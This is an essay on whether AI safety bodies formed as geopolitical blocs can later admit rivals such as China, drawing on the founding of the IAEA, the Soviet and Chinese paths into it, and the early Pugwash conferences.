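# Can AI safety institutions founded as geopolitical blocs later include their rivals?

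## What it means for a bloc to include its rival

In international cooperation on AI safety, governments try to agree on shared principles, tests and limits for advanced artificial intelligence so that a system built in one country does not do serious harm in others. A model that helps someone design a pathogen or breaks into computer networks can do damage far from the company that trained it. A government that regulates only its own companies therefore leaves its citizens exposed to models from foreign companies. The states that met at the Bletchley summit in Britain in 2023, including the United States and China, declared many of the risks "inherently international in nature".

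The United States and China matter far more than other countries. The United States holds roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, according to a United Nations scientific panel cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). An arrangement that excludes either country would miss much of what it would need to cover.

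States nevertheless find it easiest to agree with their friends. The political scientist Christina Davis examined more than 200 multilateral economic organisations and reports in *Who Joins the Club?* (2025) that a country is more likely to belong if it has alliances with the other members or votes as they do at the United Nations. Most organisations keep their entry conditions vague and put candidates to a vote, so members can admit an ally easily and keep an adversary waiting. *Members Only*, Genieser's interview with Davis, compares these organisations to golf clubs, where a newcomer needs a sponsor and has to guess at the rules, rather than soccer teams, which choose players on performance.

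There are sound reasons for this preference. In *The Role of Rivals in International Organizations*, a review of Davis's book on the subject, Carnegie (2024) warns that a rival, once admitted, might block the agenda, take sensitive information, use the economic gains of membership to grow stronger, or abandon the reforms it made to get in. But Carnegie also notes that membership gives officials from hostile states a place to explain themselves and deal with surprises, and that some bodies, including arms control arrangements, arguably exist to restrain states that distrust each other. Davis's evidence comes mainly from economic organisations, and Carnegie suggests that the wish to constrain a rival may matter more in security bodies. AI does not fit clearly into either category because it has both commercial and military value.

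### Blocs, rivals and safety regimes

A *bloc* is a group of states that cooperates partly to counter, or keep ahead of, a state outside it. Its members usually want other things from each other as well, such as trade or common technical standards. Scholars call cooperation in small groups *minilateralism*, a term the political economist Miles Kahler coined in 1992, according to *New Multilateralism* (2021). Not every such group is a bloc, since a few states may work together simply because a small group moves faster, with no adversary in mind.

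A bloc's *rival* is the state its founders wanted to counter or exclude. For most AI blocs the rival is China, and for the organisation China has founded it is the United States.

A *safety regime* is a set of shared rules and practices meant to reduce the dangers of a technology. These can range from voluntary principles to limits that inspectors check. Political scientists speak of a regime wherever states have come to expect the same conduct from each other, even without a headquarters or a treaty. An organisation can be both a bloc and a safety regime, because a bloc is defined by who cooperates and against whom, while a safety regime is defined by what its participants do about a danger.

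### Three kinds of inclusion

*Membership* gives a country a say in a body's decisions, as China has had in the World Trade Organization (WTO) since 2001. Attendance is a weaker form of inclusion. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* reports that individual Chinese experts joined some of the San Francisco meetings of a network of AI safety institutes, but that China was not a formal member of the network. These institutes are government-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. How much power a member has depends on the voting procedure. Under a *consensus rule*, any single member can block a decision, so founders who admit a rival give it a veto.

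*Rule adoption without membership* means that a state accepts a body's standards but has no seat in it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, has 38 members, but according to its *Members and partners*, its standards help drive reform in more than 100 countries. The nearest example involving a rival and AI is China, though it is less clear-cut. Participants in a July 2026 discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues observed that Chinese AI law contains the same risk categories (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) as the international AI safety reports. But China was among the 30 countries that collaborated on the interim edition in 2024, so it had some chance to influence the categories it adopted.

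*Joint technical work* requires neither a seat in the bloc nor shared rules. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, which helped advance arms control agreements during the Cold War. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) distinguishes coordination, in which governments endorse common aims and pursue them separately, from collaboration, in which they carry out a task together. The statement that ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed in Seoul in 2024 was coordination, while the American and British safety institutes' joint test of a model was collaboration. The paper also describes a case of one-way sharing in the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of a device that prevents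 the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for the United States too.

These kinds of inclusion do not always occur together, since a member may ignore the rules it voted for and a state with no vote may follow them closely. Which result is better depends on whether one cares more about a state's voice or its conduct, and writers on AI governance who call for "including China" do not always say which they mean.

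### What can become of a rival outside the door

A rival may join while the members are still drafting the rules. It then bargains over the text, as the Soviet Union did over the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency in the 1950s, and the founders have to give up part of what they wanted.

A rival may also join later through *accession*, which means joining an existing organisation or treaty on the terms it sets for newcomers. Since the text already exists, the bargaining is about what the applicant must change at home. Davis finds that allies join faster and on easier terms. The Soviet Union and China stayed outside the trade regime for more than fifty years, while Japan and South Korea, as Cold War allies of the United States, had help getting in.

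Following the bloc's rules from outside is easier for everybody, because the members don't have to vote on admission and the rival doesn't have to submit to anyone's authority. But because the rival remains outside, it can stop whenever it likes, and nobody has the right to check its compliance unless it separately agrees to inspection.

The rival may instead found an organisation to compete with the one that excluded or disappointed it. Morse and Keohane (2014), in *Contested multilateralism*, call this competitive regime creation. They argue that it becomes likely when a group of dissatisfied states cannot change an existing institution from within, has the means to build another, and either fails to convince the incumbents that it will do so or finds that some members block the change anyway. The group may include states that never belonged to the older body. The new body counts as a challenge,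 in their account, only if its rules conflict with the old ones or significantly modify them. Davis gives the example of China's Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which the United States and Japan declined to join. China's World AI Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement 29 countries signed in July 2026, may prove to be another.

*Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* argues that founding a competing organisation can lead to an accommodation with the older one, because such a costly venture shows the older institution's members that the founders are serious. The outcomes can also follow one another or overlap. China waited outside the trade regime, joined it on demanding terms, and some years later set up its own development bank.

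Admitting a rival changes the bloc as well as the rival. Carnegie points out that trade rules became more explicit and much stricter as membership spread beyond the original like-minded group, most visibly in 1995, when the WTO replaced the looser General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. Members who do not trust a newcomer can add monitoring and penalties, classify documents, or settle matters in a smaller circle first, as WTO members did in the "green room". Some of these changes make a regime stronger, but settling matters in a smaller circle can leave the rival with little influence. Judging any one case therefore requires knowing how the rules changed, as well as who was outside and what brought them in or kept them out.

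### From principles to inspected limits

How hard it is to include a rival depends a good deal on what the participants are asked to do.

Endorsing voluntary principles is the least demanding form of inclusion. A government that signs a statement on trustworthy AI reveals no secrets, gives up no capability, and loses little if another signatory breaks its word. Bucknall and colleagues judge shared protocols and best practices to be among the easier areas for rivals to cooperate on for roughly this reason, since the work involves recording what all sides already know and requires no access to anyone else's systems. Because a government risks so little by signing, its signature is weak evidence of how it will behave.

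Sharing test results requires more trust. If two governments exchange findings on whether a new model can attack computer networks, each has to believe that the other tested honestly and will keep the results confidential. The results are sensitive because the prompts and techniques that draw out a model's highest performance in a test can also help a competitor improve its own model. Joint testing requires even more trust, since the partner may need privileged access to the model and the testing equipment. Bucknall and colleagues suggest starting with less sensitive subjects, such as a model's tendency to produce false or biased content. Each side also needs an agency that can do the testing and speak for its government, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Dialogue* (2026) finds no clearly empowered one in either Washington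 or Beijing.

Inspected limits are the most demanding form of inclusion. A limit might cap the computing power used to train a model, or forbid the release of *frontier AI* (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) until it has passed certain tests. A state that keeps to such a limit while its rival secretly breaks it may fall behind in a technology with military uses. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may refuse limits altogether unless they can check on each other. *Verification* refers to the methods one party uses to check that another keeps an agreement. The best-known form in the nuclear field is *safeguards*, the accounting and inspection system used to check whether a state has diverted nuclear material to weapons.

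Baker and colleagues write that inspectors verifying an AI agreement would have to confirm that a state's declared computing is what the state says it is, and establish that the state has no undeclared computing of any size. They describe six largely independent ways to do this, ranging from security features inside chips and monitoring devices attached to them to interviews, whistleblower programmes and espionage. As of mid-2025, many of the technical methods did not yet exist or had never been tested against a determined cheat. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful because they argue that physical inspection of data centres can often substitute for missing technology. Relying on inspection replaces an engineering problem with a political one, since states would have to let a rival's inspectors into their data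 centres.

The search for hidden computing looks like the weak point. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think that if dangerous systems came to need much less hardware, monitoring known facilities and tracking new chips from the factory would stay feasible, but finding concealed sites would not. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about ten megawatts, enough for some 10,000 high-end chips, but may miss smaller ones, which look like other buildings. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that inspectors would also have to catch violations faster as a pause goes on, because chips keep accumulating even when everyone honours it. A state that starts cheating in the fifth year could therefore get further ahead in a given number of months than if it had started in the first.

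The rules that depend most on the rival's participation are also the hardest to agree on with it. Like-minded states can adopt principles among themselves without losing anything. If they alone accept a cap on dangerous development, they bear the burden while much of the danger remains. Verification could also give an excluded state a reason to cooperate. The United States uses *export controls*, national restrictions on selling sensitive goods or technology abroad, to limit more than a dozen countries' access to high-end AI chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks on how buyers use the chips could replace some of the blanket bans.

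### Who belongs where

Four older forums recur in the history of AI governance. The G7 began as a 1975 summit of Western market democracies at Rambouillet in France, and consists of the United States, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Canada. The OECD includes all seven and has grown from 20 founding members to 38. Eight more countries are in accession talks, and China is not among the eight listed in the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Türkiye-OECD Relations*. The G20 consists of nineteen large economies, including the United States, China and Russia, plus the European Union and the African Union. The United Nations has 193 member states and convened all of them in Geneva in July 2026 for the first session of its dialogue on AI governance.

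A member of a broad forum can still be excluded from its meetings. The G20's host controls the invitations, and the American list for the December 2026 summit in Miami leaves out South Africa, a full member, and adds Poland, according to The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026). Rivals can also deal with each other outside these forums. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

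The newer AI bodies have different origins. The Global Partnership on AI began in 2020 among democracies, without China. The British hosts of the Bletchley summit invited China from the first day. Tanner and colleagues' participants counted no Western signatories to China's own organisation, though declining to sign is different from never being asked. Outsiders sometimes cannot tell which happened. China was not a member of the network of safety institutes, and observers cited by DigiChina wondered whether the organisers had wanted only like-minded partners, whether the Chinese bureaucracy had been too slow to set up an institute, or whether officials in Beijing had feared the embarrassment of announcing one and then not being invited. The network was acting as a bloc only if the first explanation is correct.

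## 1946–1984: how the Soviet Union and then China entered the International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna promotes civilian nuclear energy and inspects nuclear plants to check that states do not divert material from them to weapons. In 1954 the United States began work on the agency's statute with friendly governments but not the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union was nevertheless a founding member when the agency opened in 1957. The founders kept out Communist China, which joined in 1984.

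### The Baruch Plan and the corner in uranium

At the start of 1946 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and the new United Nations set up a commission to control them. A committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal advised the American government that inspectors alone could not stop a country with its own nuclear industry from making bombs. The committee proposed an international authority that would own or run every plant able to produce significant amounts of *fissile material*, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Once the authority was operating effectively, the United States would destroy its bombs. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented this plan to the commission in June 1946, adding that the authority should be able to punish violators and that no great power should be able to veto the punishment.

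Moscow refused because, as Fischer explains in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, Soviet leaders regarded agreement among the great powers, each with its veto, as essential. Stalin had also ordered a bomb programme within weeks of Hiroshima, and he had no intention of stopping it while the Americans kept their weapons and waited for a new agency, probably under Western leadership, to prove itself. Fischer, who helped negotiate the IAEA's statute and then worked at the agency until 1981, thinks many other countries' rulers would also have balked at handing over so much power.

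The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first outlaw nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and only then discuss controls. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed that countries, itself included, report on their nuclear programmes and open them to inspection. This resembled the scheme most countries accepted some twenty years later, but the United States and its allies found it inadequate. The commission gave up in 1949 after about 200 sessions. Each government wanted the other to take the greater risk first. The Soviet Union would have had to stop short of a bomb under Baruch's plan while the United States still had some, and the United States would have had to disarm under Gromyko's before anyone could check on the Soviet programme.

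Some American officials preferred to make outsiders renounce nuclear weapons as a condition of entry. In October 1946 a delegate to the talks suggested that the United States and its allies control so much of the world's uranium that "those nations left without the circle must pay the price of admission". Together with Britain and Canada, the United States bought almost all the uranium mined outside the Soviet bloc for several years. But the Soviet Union found the uranium it needed elsewhere, so the allies could not use their supply to make it accept the condition. It tested a bomb in August 1949, though some American officials had expected it to need as long as twenty years. Britain tested one in 1952.

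### Atoms for Peace and Molotov's objection

President Dwight Eisenhower made a more modest proposal in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953. The nuclear powers would each give some of their uranium and fissile material to a new agency, which would guard it and distribute it for electricity and other civilian uses. This would leave them less material for bombs. Eisenhower said that the Soviet Union would have to contribute. He thought the plan's great virtue was that it could start without a complete system of worldwide inspection, the subject on which the earlier talks had failed.

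The United States also wanted to win its argument with the Soviet Union over nuclear weapons. The State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations* (1956), an internal draft, credits the speech with countering a successful Soviet campaign for a ban on them. The same passage attributes to the American people a "genuine humanitarian desire" to share the benefits of the atom.

John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, opened private talks with the Soviet ambassador in January 1954. Moscow agreed to negotiate if the talks alternated between Eisenhower's proposed agency and a Soviet proposal for an unconditional promise never to use nuclear weapons. The Americans refused to make that promise because they regarded nuclear weapons as the West's strongest defence. They argued that a paper ban might tempt an aggressor to attack in the hope that the victim would hesitate to use them.

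In April the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, objected to Dulles that the contributions would be too small to reduce anybody's arsenal, and that reactors that generate electricity also produce material for weapons. Part of the uranium in a reactor turns into plutonium, which a chemical plant can separate from the used fuel. An agency that helped countries build reactors could therefore increase the world's supply of bomb material. Fischer quotes the American diplomat Gerard Smith, who had to explain to Dulles that Molotov understood the matter better than Dulles did. Smith recalled that when the Soviets asked how the United States would prevent the spread of such material, the best available answer was that "ways could be found".

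Molotov used the point to press for his ban, but he was right about the physics. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

### Drafting with seven friends

On 1 May 1954 the United States told Moscow that it felt free to create the agency with other interested countries, and that Soviet participation would always be welcome. It began assembling a group that summer. According to the State Department, it first approached Britain and Canada, its closest partners in atomic matters, and then added France and the two chief uranium producers, Belgium and South Africa. Australia and Portugal brought the group to eight, counting the United States, and it now included every substantial uranium producer outside the communist countries. American officials also considered inviting Brazil and India, recognizing that a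 group with no Latin American member, and with only Australia and South Africa representing Asia and Africa, would have trouble at the United Nations. But they decided that eight governments were already rather many for drafting.

The Soviet Union's absence changed the agency's design. A bank of fissile material made sense as a step towards disarmament only if both superpowers contributed to it, and the United States had nothing to gain by giving up part of its stock alone. The first American and British drafts therefore made the agency a clearing house that would match countries that needed material with countries willing to supply it. A later version allowed the agency to act as both a bank and a clearing house.

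The draft that the eight governments published in August 1955 gave most of the power to a sixteen-seat board. The five leading contributors of fissile material and technical help would hold seats for as long as they kept their lead, eight uranium producers would share five more, and a conference of all member countries would elect the other six and approve the budget. Inspection was a modest part of the scheme. Only countries that took the agency's help would have to accept inspection, and the March 1955 version had left it off the list of the agency's official functions.

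The eight had left room for the Soviet Union to join. The statute would take effect after eight countries ratified it, including at least three of the United States, Britain, Canada, France and the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union could therefore be a founding member, but the agency could be founded without it. When the eight discussed permanent seats on the board, they worried, among other things, that the board would become too large if countries such as the Soviet Union and India joined.

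The eight still meant to finish the text themselves and then invite other governments to accede to it. As Bechhoefer and Stein record in *Atoms for Peace* (1957), Burma and India complained in the General Assembly in 1954 that Asia had no part in the drafting, and a year later Indonesia, Syria, Liberia and Israel were among those asking for a larger role for countries without nuclear industries. The eight gave way in the autumn of 1955 and promised an international conference on the final text. Much of the pressure to open the drafting thus came from states the group had not been formed to counter.

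### Why Moscow changed its mind

The Soviet position had begun to soften in September 1954, when Moscow offered to examine American ideas for preventing the diversion of material. In November it stopped insisting on a ban before talks on peaceful uses. On 18 July 1955 it announced that it would join the negotiations and contribute 50 kilograms of fissile material once the agency existed.

Soviet leaders could no longer prevent the agency by staying out, and doing so would have left the peaceful uses of nuclear energy under American leadership. Joining also offered them political influence and contact with foreign scientists. The two powers were starting to compete for other countries' friendship by offering research reactors. The United States signed its first agreement of this kind with Turkey in May 1955, under its new atomic energy law, and had agreements with 42 countries by the end of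 1959. Fischer adds that the bargain would have been inconceivable in the last years of Stalin, who died in March 1953.

It is hard to say how much the American decision to go ahead helped bring in the Soviet Union, which held out for more than fourteen months after the announcement. But by the time it agreed to join, the eight negotiating countries had a text and the reactor deals had begun, so what it would lose by staying out was easier to see.

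The Soviet Union also gave up little by joining. Inspections would come with the agency's assistance, and Bechhoefer and Stein, who had both advised the American negotiators, expected that countries with substantial stocks of fissile material would probably never ask for that assistance. The Soviet Union could therefore help govern the system without admitting inspectors itself.

The Soviet government's view of inspection then changed quickly. In July it wanted an agency that would give advice and sponsor deals between states, with each recipient looking after its own material. At the end of August, experts from six countries met in Geneva to discuss how to detect diversion of nuclear material. Isidor Rabi, the head of the American delegation, reported that his Soviet counterparts were not particularly enthusiastic about inspection but did not deny that it could work. On 1 October the Soviet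 government accepted the eight-nation draft as a basis for negotiation and proposed that the agency hold fissile material itself and employ inspectors. The State Department called this a radical change and thought the Geneva talks might have contributed to it.

Moscow also proposed that the eight countries meet with the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia. The Americans hurried to send out their own invitations so that the Soviets would not be the ones to call the meeting, and they invited India and Brazil as well. The group thus grew from eight to twelve by adding two communist and two developing countries.

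### What the newcomers changed

The twelve countries worked on the text in Washington from 27 February to 18 April 1956. They kept the earlier draft's structure, but the newcomers won changes that mattered to them.

The Soviet Union obtained a link between the agency and the UN Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. The agency had to notify the Council if its work raised a question of international security. The agency's board could find a country in breach, stop assisting it and ask for the return of materials, but anything more forceful would probably depend on the Council. Baruch had tried to remove the veto over such measures ten years earlier.

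No country received a veto within the agency. Under the State Department's *Draft Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1956), the board would decide most matters by simple majority and the budget by two-thirds. The Soviet Union later tried and failed to raise the budget threshold to three-quarters. Its seat on the board gave it a voice and many opportunities to delay decisions, but the other members could outvote it.

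India devised the formula for the agency's board. It would include the five countries most advanced in nuclear technology and the most advanced country in each region that the five did not cover. Two uranium producers, one supplier of technical assistance and ten elected members would bring the total to 23. The text did not name the five, but everyone understood that they were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. The formula thus gave the Soviet Union a lasting seat without requiring the other members to grant it a special privilege.

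Safeguards became stronger after the group grew. While preparing for the enlarged talks, officials from the US State and Defense departments and the Atomic Energy Commission agreed that the agency needed clearer and wider inspection powers. Soviet participation had revived the idea of a bank of nuclear material, and the Americans now set minimum conditions for entrusting it with their own. The twelve-nation draft allowed the agency to approve plant designs, require operating records, and control what happened to plutonium recovered from used fuel. It also gave inspectors access "at all times to all places, persons and data" needed to account for the material.

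This fits Carnegie's observation that trade rules became more explicit as membership spread beyond like-minded states, though the resistance at the Washington talks came more from India than from the Soviet Union. India wanted to leave safeguards until the agency began to negotiate with individual countries, and to exempt natural uranium, which it planned to use in its own reactor. France, which resented American efforts to keep it from getting the bomb, sided with India on uranium. The United States, Britain and Canada defeated most of these proposals, but India secured a phrase that limited the agency's rights to those relevant to each project or arrangement.

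Eighty-two states met in New York in September 1956 to settle the final text. The twelve states that had written the draft defended it, helped by a rule that any amendment needed the support of two-thirds of the participants. Homi Bhabha, who led India's nuclear programme, objected that a country that got its first reactor through the agency would never be free of inspectors, because safeguards would follow the material through each generation of fuel. He also disliked the requirement to deposit surplus plutonium with the agency, which he said would allow "23 gentlemen in Vienna" to dominate the countries they helped. The French and Swiss delegations found a compromise on the plutonium.

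Thailand, evidently at American prompting, proposed adding a clause to the agency's statute that would let a state ask for safeguards on any of its own nuclear activities. Some delegates thought this naive because they could not imagine a government volunteering for inspection. A decade or so later, the clause became a legal basis for inspecting the entire civilian nuclear industry of countries that had renounced nuclear weapons.

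On 23 October 1956, 81 states adopted the agency's statute. *The origins of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (Goldschmidt, 1977) calls the vote a major step towards worldwide control of nuclear energy. Within days the Soviet Union had invaded Hungary, and Israel, Britain and France had invaded Egypt. The statute still took effect in July 1957.

### Six years of obstruction

The board was soon quarrelling over nearly everything. Ralph Bunche, a senior UN official who attended several times, said the Cold War raged more violently there than in the UN itself. The board met 84 times between October 1957 and the end of June 1958, and spent 25 meetings on whether to hire the first staff for a safeguards division. In June 1958 India proposed postponing the creation of the division, with Soviet support, but the proposal lost by 17 votes to 6.

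Soviet delegates described safeguards as a spider's web in which capitalists meant to trap the developing countries. This propaganda was useful with governments that already saw inspection as a new form of colonialism. The United States had also given Moscow a reason to lose interest. In 1958 it agreed to supply nuclear material to Euratom, the atomic energy community of six West European countries, and to let Euratom inspect its own members. The American governor on the IAEA's board, Robert McKinney, warned Washington that without a compromise "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished", but Eisenhower and the State Department gave priority to European unity and to binding West Germany into it.

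Fischer considers the agreement's consequences for safeguards serious. The Soviet Union feared a West German bomb more than any other, and the agreement deprived it of any oversight of West Germany's nuclear industry through the IAEA, so it had little to gain from a strong inspection system. The Americans had brought the Soviet Union into the IAEA, then moved the inspections it cared about most to an organisation of their allies.

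Because the agency decided by majority vote, work on safeguards continued, though slowly. Japan volunteered to be inspected first, for a research reactor running on three tons of Canadian uranium, and the board approved the arrangements in January 1959 by 16 votes to 2 with 4 abstentions. In 1961 the board adopted general rules for reactors with a heat output of up to 100 megawatts, which covered research reactors but not large power stations. Inspectors normally had to give at least a week's notice, and the host country could reject any individual inspector. That same year, the members chose the Swedish scientist Sigvard Eklund as director general over Soviet objections. The Soviet governor, Vassily Emelyanov, walked out and announced that he would not answer Eklund's letters.

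If the agency had required consensus, the Soviet Union could have blocked both the inspection of Japan's reactor and the 1961 rules. Majority voting created the risk that the Soviet Union would leave the agency or ignore it. It did neither, perhaps because the decisions it opposed unsuccessfully placed no obligations on it.

### The turn of 1963

In June 1963 Emelyanov voted to extend safeguards to reactors of every size. He told a startled board that the Soviet Union had always regarded safeguards as the agency's most important task.

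The French governor on the board attributed the change to the easing of tension after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which also led to the treaty of August 1963 banning most nuclear tests. China may also have contributed. The Soviet Union had trained Chinese scientists and helped with their bomb programme before the two countries fell out, and could now expect some of the resulting weapons to be aimed at Soviet cities. Nikita Khrushchev said a prototype bomb was already packed for China when Moscow cancelled the shipment, though Fischer treats his account with caution. But Fischer has no doubt that the underlying cause was West Germany's growing nuclear industry. Nobody could be sure in 1963 that the IAEA would ever inspect that industry, but stronger international safeguards were the most likely way to get inspectors in.

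This explanation also accounts for Moscow's earlier hostility, since it supported safeguards when it saw a chance that they would restrain the country it feared. Better relations with Washington made it easier to support them openly. It is harder to argue that six years together in Vienna had persuaded Soviet officials of the merits of inspection, although their seats on the board let them act on their new interest at once.

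The agency's board replaced its convoluted 1961 safeguards rules with a clearer system in 1965, and extended it to plants that process used fuel in 1966 and to plants that make new fuel in 1968. By June 1970 it had approved agreements with 32 states, covering 68 research reactors and 10 power reactors. The agency's safeguards budget rose from $354,000 in 1965 to almost $1.3 million in 1970.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the two superpowers helped to draft, took effect in 1970 and gave IAEA inspectors a much larger task. Member states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. When a committee worked out the details in 1970 and 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union both pressed for rigorous inspection. The American allies in Euratom bargained for limits and won a rule that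 confined routine visits to agreed points in each plant. By then the disagreement was mainly between the countries that had nuclear weapons and the countries without them, which would have to accept inspection.

### Beijing outside, Taiwan inside

Communist China's exclusion began before anyone had drafted the agency's statute. In January 1954 Molotov proposed that Beijing take part in the atomic talks as one of five powers with special responsibility for peace. Dulles replied that the United States would not attend any conference with the Chinese Communists on that basis.

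The IAEA's statute later excluded Communist China without naming it. Only members of the United Nations or one of its specialised agencies could become initial members of the IAEA. Bechhoefer and Stein note that this left every state eligible except Communist China, North Korea, East Germany, Outer Mongolia and the Viet Minh. The government in Taiwan held China's seat at the United Nations and also represented China at the IAEA.

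The Soviet Union and its allies challenged Taiwan's credentials at every annual conference, and the United States gathered enough votes to defeat each challenge. Meanwhile, China tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964. In October 1971 the UN General Assembly recognised the People's Republic as the only lawful representative of China. The IAEA's board did the same in December, and Taiwan lost its seat. The agency ended its technical projects in Taiwan the next year but continued to inspect the island's nuclear plants, with Beijing's tacit consent.

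After the agency opened the way for Beijing to join, China made no formal response until 1983, when it applied for membership. It quickly won approval and joined in 1984. Joining committed a state only to paying its share of the agency's costs, and China, as a nuclear power, did not have to accept inspection of its whole nuclear industry. It later received one of the board seats reserved for countries with the most advanced nuclear technology. The members had settled the main safeguards rules more than a decade before China joined, so China accepted rules it had not helped write.

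China's entry is the clearer case of a country joining after the founding, but the obstacle to it was unusual. For most of the period, governments were arguing over who represented China, not whether a hostile state could be trusted with a vote. The UN General Assembly settled that argument in 1971, in a vote that had nothing to do with nuclear energy.

### How far the precedent goes

Historians disagree about what the agency's founding achieved. The University of Vienna's *The Creation of the IAEA* presents it as a remarkable feat of cooperation in a divided world, and Fischer calls the agreement part of the first major thaw between Moscow and Washington since the war. The State Department's own account supports a less generous reading, that Atoms for Peace was primarily a reply to Soviet propaganda.

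The historian John Krige has linked the programme to scientific intelligence. At an international conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy in Geneva in August 1955, Soviet scientists had their first chance since the war to meet Western colleagues outside the Soviet Union, and each side could judge the other's progress. Vienna was also convenient for spies, and some were believed to work at the agency or in the delegations to it. These motives could easily coexist. Propaganda explains a good deal about the 1953 speech. The strongest evidence of cooperation on safeguards comes from after 1963.

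The Soviet case offers less support than it first appears to for founding a bloc and admitting its rival later, because the Soviet Union never had to join a finished organisation. Eisenhower had named it as a necessary participant from the start. The Americans drafted the statute without it only after it had put conditions on taking part. They sent it the text more than three weeks before they circulated it to other governments, and let it join the drafting almost a year before the statute was adopted.

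Countries also joined the agency in the hope of getting reactors, training and uranium, and accepted inspection as a condition of receiving them. In the mid-1950s governments expected nuclear power to provide cheap electricity, and Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted power "too cheap to meter". An AI body that offered only tests and restrictions would not have similar benefits to attract members.

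The IAEA did not restrain the United States or the Soviet Union. The United States pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 to the agency's bank of fissile material, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20, but hardly any material ever reached Vienna. Between 1952 and 1960 the American arsenal grew from about 1,200 warheads to 18,700 and the Soviet one from about 50 to 1,700. Fischer judges the agency to have been essentially irrelevant to the arms race for nearly forty years. The superpowers did eventually cooperate on inspecting other countries, which suited them both. The United States and China have most of the computing power for AI, so an agreement modelled on the IAEA could leave the largest developers free to continue.

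## 1957–1985: the Pugwash meetings of scientists from both sides

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs are private meetings at which scientists from rival countries discuss nuclear weapons and other dangers of modern science. They are an early example of *unofficial dialogue*, or track two, in which experts talk without formally representing their governments. American and Chinese AI specialists hold similar talks today. The first conference took place in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in July 1957, the same month the IAEA's statute took effect. American, Soviet and Chinese scientists all attended, so the founders never had to decide whether to admit a rival later. The participants also discussed the great powers' own arsenals, which the IAEA did not address, but none of them could commit a government to anything.

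### The manifesto and the first meeting

On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a statement in London warning that the hydrogen bomb threatened the future of the human race. The statement urged scientists to "assemble in conference" and discuss the danger. It became known as the Russell–Einstein manifesto because Albert Einstein had signed it shortly before his death. Nine of its eleven signatories had won Nobel prizes, but only one, the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld, came from a communist country (Kraft and Sachse, *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, 2020). Russell, a staunch anti-communist, worked on the plan with the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, an open communist, and both men had contacts among prominent Soviet scientists.

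Four days after the announcement, the Canadian-born industrialist Cyrus Eaton wrote to Russell and offered to pay for a conference (Spencer, 2007, *Pugwash and the Bomb*). The organisers at first expected to meet in India. According to McMaster University's *The Pugwash Conference*, Eaton's one condition was that they meet in his birthplace, where he had a summer home.

Twenty-two scientists from ten countries came to the first meeting in 1957. The names under the closing statement, reproduced in Thinkers Lodge's *Statement of International Meeting* (1957), include six Americans, three Soviet scientists and the Chinese physicist Zhou Peiyuan. The IAEA's founders had just written membership rules that kept Zhou's government out. Russell and Eaton invited individuals, so they did not have to decide which government represented China.

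### Who chose the delegates

In December 1957 the organisers set up a Continuing Committee of five: Russell, the British physicists Cecil Powell and Joseph Rotblat, the American biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch, and the Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn. The committee chose the venues and the programme and invited the guests, often on a colleague's personal recommendation. In 1958 it grew to nine, with three scientists each from the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. Nobody could formally join Pugwash, and an invitation one year did not guarantee another. A seat on the committee was therefore the closest thing to membership, and no Chinese scientist held one during the years China took part.

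The conferences lasted three to five days. Participants read each other's papers beforehand and were not allowed to attribute what they heard to anyone afterward. The committee set aside small rooms for private conversations and held evening concerts and banquets so that people would keep talking. Rotblat, who became secretary general in 1959, maintained that the scientists came "representing nobody but ourselves".

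This was truer of the Western participants than of the others. Kraft and Sachse, drawing on archival studies of several countries, report that the Soviet bloc and China chose delegates for their political reliability, briefed them before each conference and debriefed them afterwards. Skobeltsyn and his colleague Alexander Topchiev belonged to the Soviet elite and had direct links to the Kremlin, whereas Rotblat and Rabinowitch were political outsiders at home. Delegates from both sides regularly took national positions, especially in a crisis. Kraft and Sachse judge that the organisers knew scientists could not really put their loyalties aside, but found the ideal useful for bringing people together and keeping them there.

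Western governments suspected that Pugwash was a communist front. Its Western leaders tried to invite scientists from both the left and the right. They were also careful about how they used the word "peace", which many people associated with Soviet propaganda. Eaton became a problem because he was a friend of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and publicly called for cooperation with Moscow. The American participants eventually refused his money, even though the same suspicions made it hard to raise funds elsewhere.

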